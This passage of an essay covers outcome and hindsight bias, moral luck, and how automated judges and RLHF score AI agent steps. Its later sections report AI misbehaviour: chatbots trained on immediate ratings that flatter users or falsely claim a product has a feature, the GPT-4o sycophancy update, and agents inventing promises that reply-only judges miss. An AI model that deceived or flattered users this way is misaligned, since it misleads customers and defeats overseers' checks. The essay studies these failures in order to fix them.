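Hedden illustrates the first premise with someone who is analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has forgotten how to write one step of the formula. One version of the formula gives exposed people a 0.999 probability of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. With no way to choose between them, the analyst puts the chance of a particular exposed person getting cancer at 0.5. That person then gets cancer. By Bayes' rule, the analyst should now be 99.9% confident in the first version, although the data are the same.

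Premise 3 is a theorem of probability, so a critic has to reject one of the first two. The first is the obvious target, at least as a claim about ideal reasoners. Arguably, one can work out by reason alone what a body of evidence supports, so a perfect reasoner would never be unsure of it. Hedden replies that perfect logic may not settle how to trade off a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data. He also borrows a case from David Christensen, in which a flawless reasoner proves a theorem and then hears that her coffee contained a drug that causes unnoticed errors in 99% of people. She should doubt her proof, even though it is correct. Hedden adds that even if ideal reasoners would never be unsure, everyone else should still update on the outcome. This last reply seems to me enough in practice, since no reviewer of a long agent run is an ideal reasoner.

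Hedden and Dorst (2021) argue in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence* that, on standard assumptions, nearly any evidence is partly evidence about what it is rational to think given one's evidence.

Kevin Dorst's *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* extends the defence to people's memories of their own opinions. Let P(e) be the probability you gave to an event *e* before it happened, and suppose you aren't sure exactly what that probability was. Let 1ₑ equal 1 if *e* happens and 0 if it doesn't. Dorst assumes that you trust your judgment at least slightly, so you expect P(e) to be higher when *e* is true. In symbols, where E is your expectation,

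E(P(e) × 1ₑ) > E(P(e)) × E(1ₑ)

Dividing both sides by E(1ₑ) gives E(P(e) | e) > E(P(e)). After e happens, your best estimate of the probability you used to assign to it should be higher than your estimate beforehand.

This directly contradicts Wittlin, who accepts that outcomes can be evidence of the real risk and of what others could have foreseen, but says it is always irrational to raise one's estimate of what one would have predicted oneself. Several readers objected to Dorst on similar grounds. One imagined asking a forecaster in 2022 who would be the next American president, then asking later what the forecast had been. The right answer is the number given in 2022, and anyone who adjusts it because of what has happened since will overrate the forecaster. Dorst replied that the number people give when pressed may not be exactly what they think. He also accepts that the shift is irrational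 for someone who knows what the earlier probability was. The readers' objection implies that if an AI agent logged its risk estimate before acting, the reviewer should take that figure from the log, though what the estimate *should* have been can remain uncertain.

Mikkel Gerken (2024) gives a different reply in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*. He agrees with the two principles behind Hedden's arguments but thinks psychologists already know them, use them in their explanations and design studies around them. Earlier work gives him some support. According to Lipshitz (1995), in a reply of the same name, Hershey and Baron (1992) had already complained in *Judgment by outcomes* that research on the subject failed to establish a bias. Lipshitz answered that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of a familiar fallacy, inferring "this decision was bad" from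 "bad decisions cause bad results" and "this result was bad". With a likelihood ratio and sensible starting odds, the probabilistic version is a legitimate but often weak inference.

Hedden's argument supports revising a probability in a certain direction after learning the outcome, but it doesn't show that people revise by the right amount. He acknowledges that they may revise too much or be motivated by a wish to protect their self-esteem. His most practical conclusion is that hiding outcomes from jurors may be a mistake. That follows only if jurors who know the outcome end up nearer the truth than jurors who don't, which depends on the measured size of the effect. The argument also doesn't justify outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey's subjects already knew the odds and had no probability to revise.

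### What many outcomes reveal

One result is weak evidence, but evidence accumulates over many results. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck. You learn something from each draw if you don't know what proportion of the cards is red, but nothing if you know that the deck is an ordinary one and you put each card back. Similarly, more runs of the backup example wouldn't help someone who already knows that the risk is 2%, but they would help a developer who doesn't know the risk, or who can see only the costs and wants to find out which policy is cheaper.

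Such a developer needs far more runs than one might guess. The probability that 30 reckless runs, all without backups, produce no loss is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. In more than half of all 30-run tests, then, the reckless policy costs nothing, while the careful one costs at least 1 per run. With 100 runs of each policy, the reckless one still does at least as well about 40% of the time, because it does so whenever it has at most one loss.

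To see how many runs would be enough, take the spread of the costs. A reckless run costs 0 or 100, with a standard deviation of 14. A careful run costs 1 or 6, with a standard deviation of 0.7. After *n* runs of each policy, the standard error of the difference between the two averages (roughly, how far chance typically moves it) is

√(14² + 0.7²) / √n ≈ 14.02 / √n

The true difference is 2.0 − 1.1 = 0.9. A common threshold for taking a difference seriously is two standard errors, which equals 0.9 when each policy is run n = (2 × 14.02 / 0.9)² times, or about 970. Even then, the measured difference has only about an even chance of passing the threshold. For an 80% chance, the developer needs about 1,960 runs of each policy. But a reviewer who knows the 2% risk can find the missing backup in the log of a single run.

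Many tests of dangerous behaviour end with no failures, and statisticians have a shortcut for this case called the *rule of three*. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This limit is the rate *p* at which *n* runs would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3 when *p* is small.

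After 30 clean runs, the upper limit on the risk is about 10%, five times the risk that already made the backup worthwhile. A developer would need about 285 clean runs to lower that limit to the break-even risk of 1.05%.

Ruling out rare catastrophes by testing can take an impractical number of runs. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million. A system that passed 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 catastrophes in a million uses. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble later use, so a thousand variations on one easy task give much less assurance than a thousand independent, realistic tests. Safety reviewers also look at near misses,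 partly because they are more common than disasters.

A catastrophe is much stronger evidence about the risk than a clean run. Suppose one engineer puts the risk at one in a million per run and another at one in a thousand. If the next run ends in disaster, the result favours the second estimate by 1,000 to 1. If it goes well, the result favours the first by only 1.001 to 1. A disaster is therefore a very good reason to revise the risk estimate for future runs, but it is a reason to fault the earlier decision only so far as the higher risk was knowable at the time.

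### Whether results matter to blame

So far we have treated the result as evidence of something else, such as a missing fact or an underestimated risk. Many people also think that results matter in themselves. Suppose two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and the brakes fail on both cars, but only one driver has a child in his path. Their decisions were equally bad, but most of us would put more blame on the driver who hit the child.

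The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) contrasts this reaction with the Control Principle, which holds that people can be morally assessed only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. Two people who differ only in things neither could control should therefore get the same assessment. *Moral luck* occurs when someone is correctly judged for something that depended significantly on factors outside their control. Bernard Williams coined the term and expected it to sound like a contradiction. He and Thomas Nagel made the problem famous in a pair of papers in 1976.

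Williams's best-known example is a version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in the South Seas. Williams suggests that only success as a painter could justify the choice to Gauguin, who can't know beforehand whether he will succeed. This directly challenges the expected-value standard, since on Williams's account the justification isn't available when the choice is made. A defender of the standard would say that success makes Gauguin glad he made the choice but doesn't make it a better choice.

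Nagel's challenge is broader, because luck in results is only one of four kinds he identifies. Another is luck in circumstances, since a man who collaborated with the Nazis might have led an exemplary life if his employer had moved him to Argentina in 1929. Nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that form their character, and earlier causes determine even people's decisions. Nagel says that if we excuse people for everything they don't control, the area left for moral judgment shrinks to "an extensionless point", and he thought the problem had no solution.

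One response is to stop blaming people for results. Adam Smith held that praise and blame should depend on intention, though he noticed that people don't actually judge that way. Michael Zimmerman's version is subtler. If two drivers are equally careless and only one hits a child, that driver is responsible for *more things* but isn't *more responsible*. This distinction fits AI incidents well. If two agents skip a backup on the same evidence and only one destroys data, a report can attribute the loss to that agent and still rate both decisions the same. Nagel objects that intentions also depend on luck, so this response removes only some of luck's influence on blame.

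Hartman instead accepts, in *In Defense of Moral Luck*, that luck in results, circumstances and character can partly determine how blameworthy someone is. This requires giving up the Control Principle in its general form.

The intuition about the drivers may also rest on a mistake about probability. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. People who read about a harmful outcome thought the harm had been more probable than people who read about a neutral one did, and consequently attributed more negligence and culpability. If that is the main reason people blame the unlucky driver more, the intuition is poor evidence that results matter in themselves. The finding doesn't refute someone who has the probabilities right and still thinks the unlucky driver is worse.

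The law is divided on whether the outcome of a crime should affect its punishment. American criminal law generally punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, even when the victim survived only by tripping at the right moment. The Model Penal Code, however, prescribes the same punishment for at least some attempts as for the completed crimes. H. L. A. Hart asked why an accident should reduce the punishment of someone who may be just as dangerous and wicked as a person who succeeds.

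For those who see blame as a tool, whether it should depend on results is a practical question. Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism* takes this view and follows Jeremy Bentham in treating punishment as justified when it prevents future harm. Severity can then depend on results if that works better. Baron and Hershey suggest that it sometimes does, because consistently punishing worse results more heavily may set a clearer precedent. But punishing only bad results is an inefficient way to discourage a careless habit that does harm 2% of the time. The penalty would have to be 50 times as large to have the same average effect as a penalty for every lapse.

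## How automated evaluators score the steps of a finished run

Reviewing trajectories by hand is slow. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), annotators needed 20 to 30 minutes per trajectory just to check errors that a model had already flagged. Training an agent can take many thousands of runs, so developers usually use a program or a second language model to score them. The evaluator's verdicts depend on the information it is given, the question in its prompt, the number it returns and how the training uses that number.

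### One reward for the whole run

The cheapest method doesn't score steps at all. The agent finishes, an automatic test (or a user who rates the run after seeing the outcome) supplies one reward, and every action in the run gets the same credit. A common training algorithm of this kind is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm computes an *advantage* for each attempt:

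advantage = (reward of this run − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Suppose two of eight equally long runs succeed and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every action in a successful run gets an advantage of about +1.7 and every action in a failed run gets about −0.6. If a successful run included a pointless detour, each action in the detour also gets about +1.7.

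The error averages out over enough attempts, because pointless detours also turn up in failed runs. But that can require a very large number of attempts, as the backup example showed, and each one takes time and money.

The alternative is *process supervision*, which scores the individual steps. Two papers on mathematical reasoning made the contrast well known: *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato and colleagues, 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023). According to the summary in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), Uesato and colleagues found that models needed step-level feedback to get their reasoning right, even where feedback on the answers alone led to a similar number of wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues found that step-level feedback also trained better verifiers, the models that check solutions. A pupil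 who reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out has committed a silent fault, and rewarding the answer reinforces both errors. But process supervision requires somebody to label the steps, and labels for algebra don't help to score an agent that issues refunds.

### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to divide up credit without step labels in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019). Their idea was to ask how likely it is, now that the result is known, that the agent took a particular action. Let π(a | x) be the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *x*, and let h(a | x, z) be the probability that it took *a* there, given that the run ended with total reward *z*. By Bayes' rule,

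h(a | x, z) / π(a | x) = P(z | x, a) / P(z | x)

If the result is more likely after *a* than it is in general, then seeing the result makes it more likely that the agent took *a*. The credit for *a* in a run that ended with reward *z* is

credit = (1 − π(a | x) / h(a | x, z)) × z

The formula holds only if every result that carries a reward is possible after *a*. If the result gives no information about whether the agent took the action, then h equals π, the bracketed term is zero, and the action gets no credit, however well the run went.

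A hypothetical coding agent runs the tests before submitting its work in 100 of its 200 runs. It also prints a cheerful progress message in half of its runs, independently of whether it runs the tests. A submission scores 1 if it passes review and 0 otherwise. Of the 100 submissions made after running the tests, 80 pass review, compared with 20 of the 100 made without running them.

- **Running the tests:** 80 of the 100 passing runs included them, so h is 0.8 and π is 0.5. Each passing run gives the action a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375.
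- **Skipping the tests:** 20 of the 100 passing runs skipped them, so the credit in a passing run is 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5.
- **Printing the message:** 50 of the 100 passing runs included it, so h and π are both 0.5 and the credit is 0.

With one reward for the whole run, the message would have shared in the credit for 50 successes.

The negative credit for skipping the tests makes sense as an average, even though this run passed. Of the runs that skipped the tests, 20 in 100 get −1.5 and the rest get 0, for an average of −0.3. This equals the pass rate without tests (0.2) minus the overall pass rate (0.5). Likewise, running the tests averages 0.8 × 0.375 = +0.3. The average credit is therefore an *ex ante* quantity, namely how much better or worse the agent can expect to do by choosing this action. The method uses results only to estimate that quantity with less noise.

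Estimating h takes many runs from comparable situations, but long agent runs rarely pass through the same situation twice. More recent systems use a language model to read the run and judge each step.

### Two views of a run and two questions about it

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* using *decision models*, which answer a question with a choice or a score between 0 and 1 instead of text. They compared three decision models with three set-ups of ordinary language models, and studied JEV, a commercial decision model, most closely. Most tests used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands to complete goals such as putting a heated mug in a cabinet.

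For each action in a recorded run, Liu and colleagues gave the judge one of two views. The *prefix view* ends with the action, before the environment's response to it. The *hindsight view* contains the whole trajectory. They removed the environment's success label and the agent's private reasoning from both views, although the last few steps of a trajectory often make the outcome fairly clear.

The prompt then included one of two questions. The *value* question is how likely the task is to succeed if the agent takes this action and then carries on as usual. The *progress* question is "Did the target action make a useful contribution toward completing the goal?" The prompt for the progress question also includes the rule that a later failure doesn't cancel earlier progress and a later success doesn't make a detour useful.

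The choice of question mattered a great deal. Liu and colleagues took 462 runs that contained both *milestones*, actions that achieve a subgoal, and *no-ops*, actions that change nothing. With the whole run visible, JEV's average scores were:

| Kind of action | Value question | Progress question |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | 0.632 | 0.659 |
| Other | 0.604 | 0.440 |
| No-op | 0.577 | 0.298 |

Within a run, milestones scored 0.36 higher than no-ops on the progress question but only 0.05 higher on the value question. The gap was larger on the progress question for all six models. Liu and colleagues explain that every action in a run has the same final outcome, so a judge that can see the ending gives nearly the same answer to the value question for every action. The value question asks for a probability as of the moment of the action, which should differ between a milestone and a no-op, but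 JEV's answers seem to mostly reflect how the run went.

The view mattered as well. In one successful run, the agent put a mug in the cabinet before heating it, took it out again, went to the microwave, opened it, heated the mug and put it back. JEV gave these answers to the progress question:

| Action | Prefix view | Prefix plus immediate response | Hindsight view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a look around the room | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
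| Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

In the prefix view, JEV gave the mistake a high score and the steps that corrected it low scores. The hindsight view fixed most of this, but putting the cold mug away, the kind of detour the prompt warns about, still scored higher than going to the microwave.

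The prefix view is fair to the agent here. The goal called for a *heated* mug and the run so far showed that the mug was cold, so the prefix was enough to show that the microwave came next. JEV did not infer this until the later steps made it explicit. The previous section described the same exception in human reviewers, who can have the whole information set and still learn from the outcome how to read it.

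JEV makes the same mistake when it chooses actions itself. Liu and colleagues collected 116 moments when the agent was at the destination with an object it still had to clean, heat or cool. JEV assigned 63.8% probability to placing the object immediately and 14.6% to the step that had to come first. When they removed the placement from the goal, leaving only "heat a mug", the probability of the required step rose to 77.6%. JEV can therefore identify the right step, but it gives a quicker one more probability when the goal includes placement.

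### What the scores do to the trained agent

To use the scores in training, Liu and colleagues added them to GRPO's advantage. If *s* is the judge's score for an action and s̄ the average score across all the attempts at that task, then

new advantage = outcome advantage + 0.5 × (s − s̄)

With the hindsight scores in the mug example, opening the microwave would get about 0.27 more than the repeated look in the same run, a small correction next to an outcome advantage of +1.7. But when all eight attempts at a task succeed, or all eight fail, the outcome advantage is zero for every action, leaving only the judge's scores to learn from.

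They trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, once for each combination of view and question. They also tested the method on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The percentages are the tasks that the trained model completed:

| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Plus value scores, prefix view | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Plus progress scores, prefix view | 78.3% | 66.6% |
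| Plus value scores, hindsight view | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Plus progress scores, hindsight view | 82.9% | 71.4% |

When JEV judged the same complete runs using two different questions, the agent trained with one question succeeded on 82.9% of the ALFWorld tasks and the agent trained with the other succeeded on 69.3%. JEV completed only 42.9% of those tasks when it acted itself, about half the better agent's rate. On tasks where one subgoal had to come first, JEV completed 14.7% and the better agent completed 86.8%. Scoring every action cost $22 to $30 per training run.

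Part of the 10-point gain could come from other differences in set-up, because Liu and colleagues took the figures for outcome reward alone from an earlier paper instead of rerunning that training. They evaluated each trained agent three times, which shows how much its performance varies between tests but not how much a second training run would differ. The comparison between questions doesn't depend on the borrowed figures, but its results weren't uniform. On WebShop, value scores with hindsight did slightly better than either kind of score with the prefix. The runs had at most 30 actions, far fewer than a long software project takes. The judges were also far from accurate, and even the model that found the most milestones left 36.5% of them out of its top-scored actions.

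### Telling the judge the score, or hiding the later steps

Liu and colleagues removed the success label. The opposite choice appears in Zhai, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentEvolver*, a system from Alibaba in which agents generate their own training tasks. Its judge receives the task, the numbered steps and the overall performance score, and labels each step GOOD or BAD. The prompt sets a different standard depending on that score:

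| Overall score | GOOD | BAD |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The step contributed to the solution | The step was irrelevant, neutral or harmful |
| Zero or negative | The step corrected or reduced an error | The step caused an error, passed it on or failed to fix it |

Sensibly reading the manual before starting can therefore earn an agent GOOD if the run succeeds and BAD if it fails for an unrelated reason, because reading the manual didn't repair anything. The instructions themselves make the verdict on a step depend on the result, apart from any unintended bias that knowing the outcome may also introduce in an AI judge.

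The system turns GOOD into +1 and BAD into −1, rescales the labels so that long runs don't dominate, and adds a separately rescaled outcome reward to the last step. A step's advantage is then the sum of its own reward and those of all later steps. This sum partly undoes the separate scoring of steps, because later rewards can offset a BAD label. Suppose a run has three steps labelled BAD, GOOD and GOOD, the outcome reward is +1, the labels have full weight and the rescaling changes nothing. The step rewards are −1, 1 and 2, and the advantages are 2, 3 and 2, so the BAD first step gets the same advantage as the GOOD last one.

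Pisupati and colleagues built *Counsel* to measure how good AI judges are, using runs from a customer-service benchmark and a data-science one. For each step, the judge sees what the agent had at that point, including its list of tools, and what the agent then did. It doesn't see later steps or its own verdicts on earlier ones. It writes a short critique and says whether the step contains an error. Three data scientists then marked each flagged error as "spot on", correctly located but poorly reasoned, or wrongly flagged.

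The annotators judged 49% of the 1,131 flags exactly right and 25% unwarranted. Raising one judge model's reasoning effort from low to high cut its share of unwarranted flags from 41% to 16%. The annotators saw only runs with at least one flag and didn't look for errors the judges had missed, so these figures don't measure how often that happened.

The judge has a prefix view, but the annotators who grade it have a hindsight view. Pisupati and colleagues gave them the full trajectory so that they had enough context. Suppose an agent enters an order number without checking it, the judge flags the step, and three steps later the number turns out to be right. An annotator may well mark the flag as unwarranted, even though it was justified by what the agent knew at the time. The annotators agreed well with one another (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but they had all seen the same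 later steps, so they could share the same error. Training a judge on these labels could teach it to predict which careless steps will turn out fine.

### Faults that the final reply doesn't reveal

Many companies check their agents more simply, by having a model read the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Mohammadi tested which faults such a judge can catch. He built a simulated support desk with a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility, refund the exact amount or pass the case on, then reply. A script produces clean runs by following the procedure perfectly. A second program changes one step of a clean run and replays it, so each faulty run has a *clean parent* that is identical except for the fault and its consequences.

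The test set had 400 runs. In 100 of them nothing was wrong, 125 had *loud* faults, which led to the wrong refund or a failure to pass the case on, and 175 had silent ones. A typical silent fault is to refund the right amount without checking whether the customer was eligible. (Mohammadi ignores the wording of the reply when he decides whether the result was correct, so a proper refund followed by an invented promise also counts as silent.)

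Four of the six fault types, covering 200 runs, leave the final reply exactly as it was in the clean parent, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot detect them. Yet a model with 14 billion parameters flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. This share is usually called *recall*, and 76% looks respectable.

The judge flags many good replies when a refund is due, so it appears to be good at finding faults that can only occur in those cases. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund and 10 of 17 that ended in a refund with a restocking fee. It flagged none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly passed the case on because the return window had closed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else.

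*Paired discrimination* removes this illusion by subtracting the judge's flags on the clean parents:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

On paired discrimination, a judge that catches every fault and never raises a false alarm scores +1. A judge that flags everything or flags at random scores 0. The reply-only judge scored exactly 0 on the four fault types that don't change the reply. When Mohammadi reran it two months later on a newer version of the software that serves the model, its recall on those types fell to between 20% and 26%, and its paired discrimination was still 0. Recall changed by up to 54 points even though the judge received the same text both times.

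Reporting silent and loud faults separately doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the loud faults, but its paired discrimination was only +0.39. It flagged 45% of the silent faults, with paired discrimination of +0.05. An even smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, with 99% recall but paired discrimination slightly below zero.

When the 14-billion-parameter model received the whole run and was told to check every step, it flagged all 200 of the faults that the reply conceals and none of the 100 clean runs. Both the whole run and the instruction mattered. When the model received the whole run but was told to judge only the reply, it scored +0.69 on those faults instead of +1.

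The judge was much worse at checking what the agent told the customer. In one run, the agent ended its reply by claiming it had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the records. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and reported no fault with a confidence of 0.92. Of the four invented promises in the test, the judge caught one, an apology with a voucher, every time. It caught the other three once in 42 attempts.

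The faults were artificial, and the results for a real agent were less favorable to the step-by-step judge. Mohammadi let the same 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 cases itself, and his rule checker found faults in 13 runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-by-step judge flagged 6 of these and the reply-only judge flagged 11. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the other 47 runs, compared with 4 for the step-by-step judge. These numbers come from one small, fairly old model and may not hold for a current one. But the zero applies to any judge, however capable, that can read only the request and a reply that the fault didn't change.

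### Steps whose value changes sign

A judge's score for a step may also change if the developer changes how the judge reads the material. In *Agent Step Value*, Zhang and Li (2026) measured how often such a change switches a step's score from helpful to harmful. They recorded an agent answering 100 medical questions from PubMed, a database of research articles, in 11 steps each. Before and after every step, a model gave probabilities for four possible answers. The *margin* is the log odds of the correct answer, and a step's value is the margin after it minus the margin before it.

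They then scored the same recorded steps in two ways. In direct scoring, the model saw only the state of the agent's work. In the other method it also saw a short summary that the same model had written from that state in a separate call, so the summary contained no new evidence. Their illustrative example has these margins:

| | Before the search | After the search | Value of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
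| Direct scoring | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Scoring with a summary | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

The search looks helpful in the first row and harmful in the second. In the real data, the two methods gave a step's value different signs in 48.3% of comparisons. Repeating the same method changed the sign in only 0.3%, so random variation between calls to the model explains almost none of the difference between methods.

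Unsupported claims in the summaries are a likely explanation. In a follow-up with longer summaries, 97 of 100 contained a claim of support for at least one specific answer before the agent had retrieved any articles. If the model treats such a claim as true when it scores the state, the margin is already high before the search, and real evidence can hardly raise it. When Zhang and Li then added an instruction to use only explicit evidence in the summaries, the average value of the 65 searches that found an article rose from −1.9 to +3.9. They didn't check the main study's shorter summaries for unsupported claims, so such claims may not account for the whole 48.3%.

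The study covers one agent workflow and one kind of question, but it suggests that step scores computed in one set-up may be unreliable in another. Averaging scores across several set-ups is also risky, because if half the signs disagree, the sign of the average can depend on how the set-ups are weighted.

### Whether an action helped and whether it was right

The judges described here answer quite different questions about a step:

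| Source | Does the judge see later steps? | Does the result enter the score? | What does the score measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, progress question with hindsight | Yes | Not as a label, but the last steps suggest it | Whether the action contributed to the goal |
| Zhai and colleagues | Yes | Yes, the judge reads the final score | Whether the step contributed to that score |
| Pisupati and colleagues | No | No | Whether the step contains an error |
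| Mohammadi, step-by-step judge | Yes | The run and the reply suggest it | Whether the agent followed the procedure |
| Zhang and Li | Only the state just after the step | Yes, the calculation uses the correct answer | Whether the step moved the model towards the correct answer |

Whether an action helped is a causal question, which we answer by using all the facts to compare what happened with what would have happened without the action. Decision quality is whether the action was right given the information available at the time.

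Suppose a customer asks for a refund and two of her orders fit the description. Say the delay from asking which one she means counts as a harm of 1, and refunding the wrong order as a harm of 40. Picking an order at random has an expected harm of 20, so the agent should ask. Instead, it guesses and happens to be right. A judge that answers the progress question with the whole run in view has good reason to score the guess highly, since it led to the refund, even though guessing was a bad decision.

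The backup example has the opposite problem. In 98 of 100 runs, the backup contributes nothing to the successful update. Read literally, the rule in *AgentEvolver* labels a step BAD if it was irrelevant or neutral in a successful run, so the backup gets −1 in those 98 runs and +1 in the two where it limits the damage. Its average label is −0.96, although backing up is clearly the better decision. Hindsight credit assignment would do better over many runs because it weights each result by its size, whereas a GOOD label is worth +1 whether the step saved a minute or prevented the loss of the company's data. The separate outcome reward would still reflect the rare disaster. A sensible judge might also count a precaution as a contribution, although the rule doesn't include that instruction.

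The causal question may still be more useful for training, because much of the luck averages out over thousands of runs, which can't happen in a review of a single run. The results on ALFWorld suggest that agents can learn a good deal from causal scores. In the mug task, the two questions even have the same answer, because the heating has to come first however lucky the agent is.

Hiding the later steps doesn't turn a causal question into one about decision quality. A judge with the prefix view that answers the value question estimates the chance of success after the action. That estimate doesn't show whether another action would have had a better chance, or whether a quick check would have been worth making first. Liu and colleagues come closest to asking about decision quality when they use the models as *actors* and ask which available action should come next, given only what the agent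 has seen. A judge could answer that question for each recorded step and compare its answer with what the agent did. But JEV got this question wrong when it favored putting the cold mug away. To judge a decision on the information available, a model has to be roughly as good at the task as a competent decision-maker. With the hindsight view, a weaker model can give useful scores, but those scores measure whether the action helped.

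An evaluator can score the quality of a decision separately from its effect on the outcome. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 papers on agents that build machine-learning models automatically. All 23 evaluated the agents mainly by how well the finished model performed, and none measured the quality of individual decisions independently of that performance. The paper proposes an evaluator in which one component rates each decision from 0 to 100 on whether it suited the data and the task, and another works out how a different choice would have changed the final result. In small trials the evaluator detected faulty decisions with an F1 score of 0.919 (a combined measure of missed faults and false alarms, where 1 is perfect), and it traced changes of between −4.9% and +8.3% in the final results to individual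 decisions. The researchers had planted the faults themselves, so the trials are weak evidence of how well it would find an agent's own mistakes. The evaluator also receives the finished models and the test data along with the logs, so the outcome is not hidden from it.

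## Training models on feedback given after the outcome

Hiding the outcome from a judge prevents some errors but can cause others, especially when the judge is a customer rating advice she was given. If she rates the advice before acting on it, her rating depends on how well she expects things to go, and the adviser has just influenced that expectation. One research group therefore proposes training chatbots on ratings given after the outcome. Another group, worried about a different failure, wants to exclude an action's later results from the reward for that action.

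### Ratings that depend on a forecast

Chatbot developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's replies, and training makes the 
preferred kind more likely. They usually give these ratings right after the conversation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards a model for raising false hopes. For example, a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution would prefer a chatbot that says a cheap set has it to one that says none does, and she learns the truth only after paying. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

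Something similar may have happened with ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. The episode is consistent with the argument but doesn't test it, since flattery can please people without changing what they expect to happen.

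### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues make the argument precise with two definitions. Let *z* be the user's state of mind after the conversation, *s* a possible state of the world, and EU(s, z) the value she can expect if the world is in state *s* and she acts as *z* leads her to. Her beliefs about the world are b(s | z). A simulator has its own information *w* and its own beliefs P(s | w). Then

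foresight value = Σₛ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σₛ P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

The chatbot's reply affects *z*, which influences the hindsight value only through what the user does. In the foresight value, *z* also determines how well she expects her action to go, so the chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making her optimistic.

In an invented example, a purchase is worth 1 if the television has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. Set B lacks 8K and set C has it. If the chatbot falsely assures the customer that B has 8K and leaves them 95% sure of it, buying B has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A simulator that gets such facts wrong 30% of the time gives B a hindsight value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and C a value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Recommending C still scores better, and the chatbot can't change the simulator's error rate by misleading the customer. For this reason, Liang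 and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to distort predictions, provided the chatbot's reply can't influence the simulator. If the simulator is a language model, the developer can leave the conversation out of its prompt.

Even an inaccurate simulator removes the reward for inflating a forecast, but it can still reward steering people towards whatever it overrates, because the chatbot influences what the customer buys. For example, if the simulator wrongly gave B an 80% chance of having 8K, buying B would score 0.6 and buying C only 0.4. Training would then favour selling B, by lying if necessary.

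### From a conversation to an update

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer the results of bad advice is hard to justify. The proposed method, *Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation* (RLHS), simulates them instead:

1. **Interaction.** A simulated customer asks the chatbot about three products.
2. **Choice.** The customer buys one of them or leaves.
3. **Outcome.** The simulator shows what happens next, such as whether the product has the required feature.
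4. **Rating.** The customer compares this experience with one at a second store and picks the better service.
5. **Update.** Training makes the chatbot more likely to give replies like those at the preferred store.

Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from looking only *N* steps ahead. They use a discount factor γ below 1, which makes each step count for less than the one before. The error in comparing two chatbots is at most γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 1.09 for 20 steps and 0.05 for 50. It covers only the error from ignoring later consequences, not errors in how the simulator predicts earlier ones.

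### Tests with simulated and real customers

The experiments covered advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each, the chatbot could see a table of three options with prices and eight features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask for this information. The chatbots were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and the simulator. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 preference pairs for each task, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation.

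They measured *true utility* separately from satisfaction. Leaving without a purchase scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the highest score is 1.

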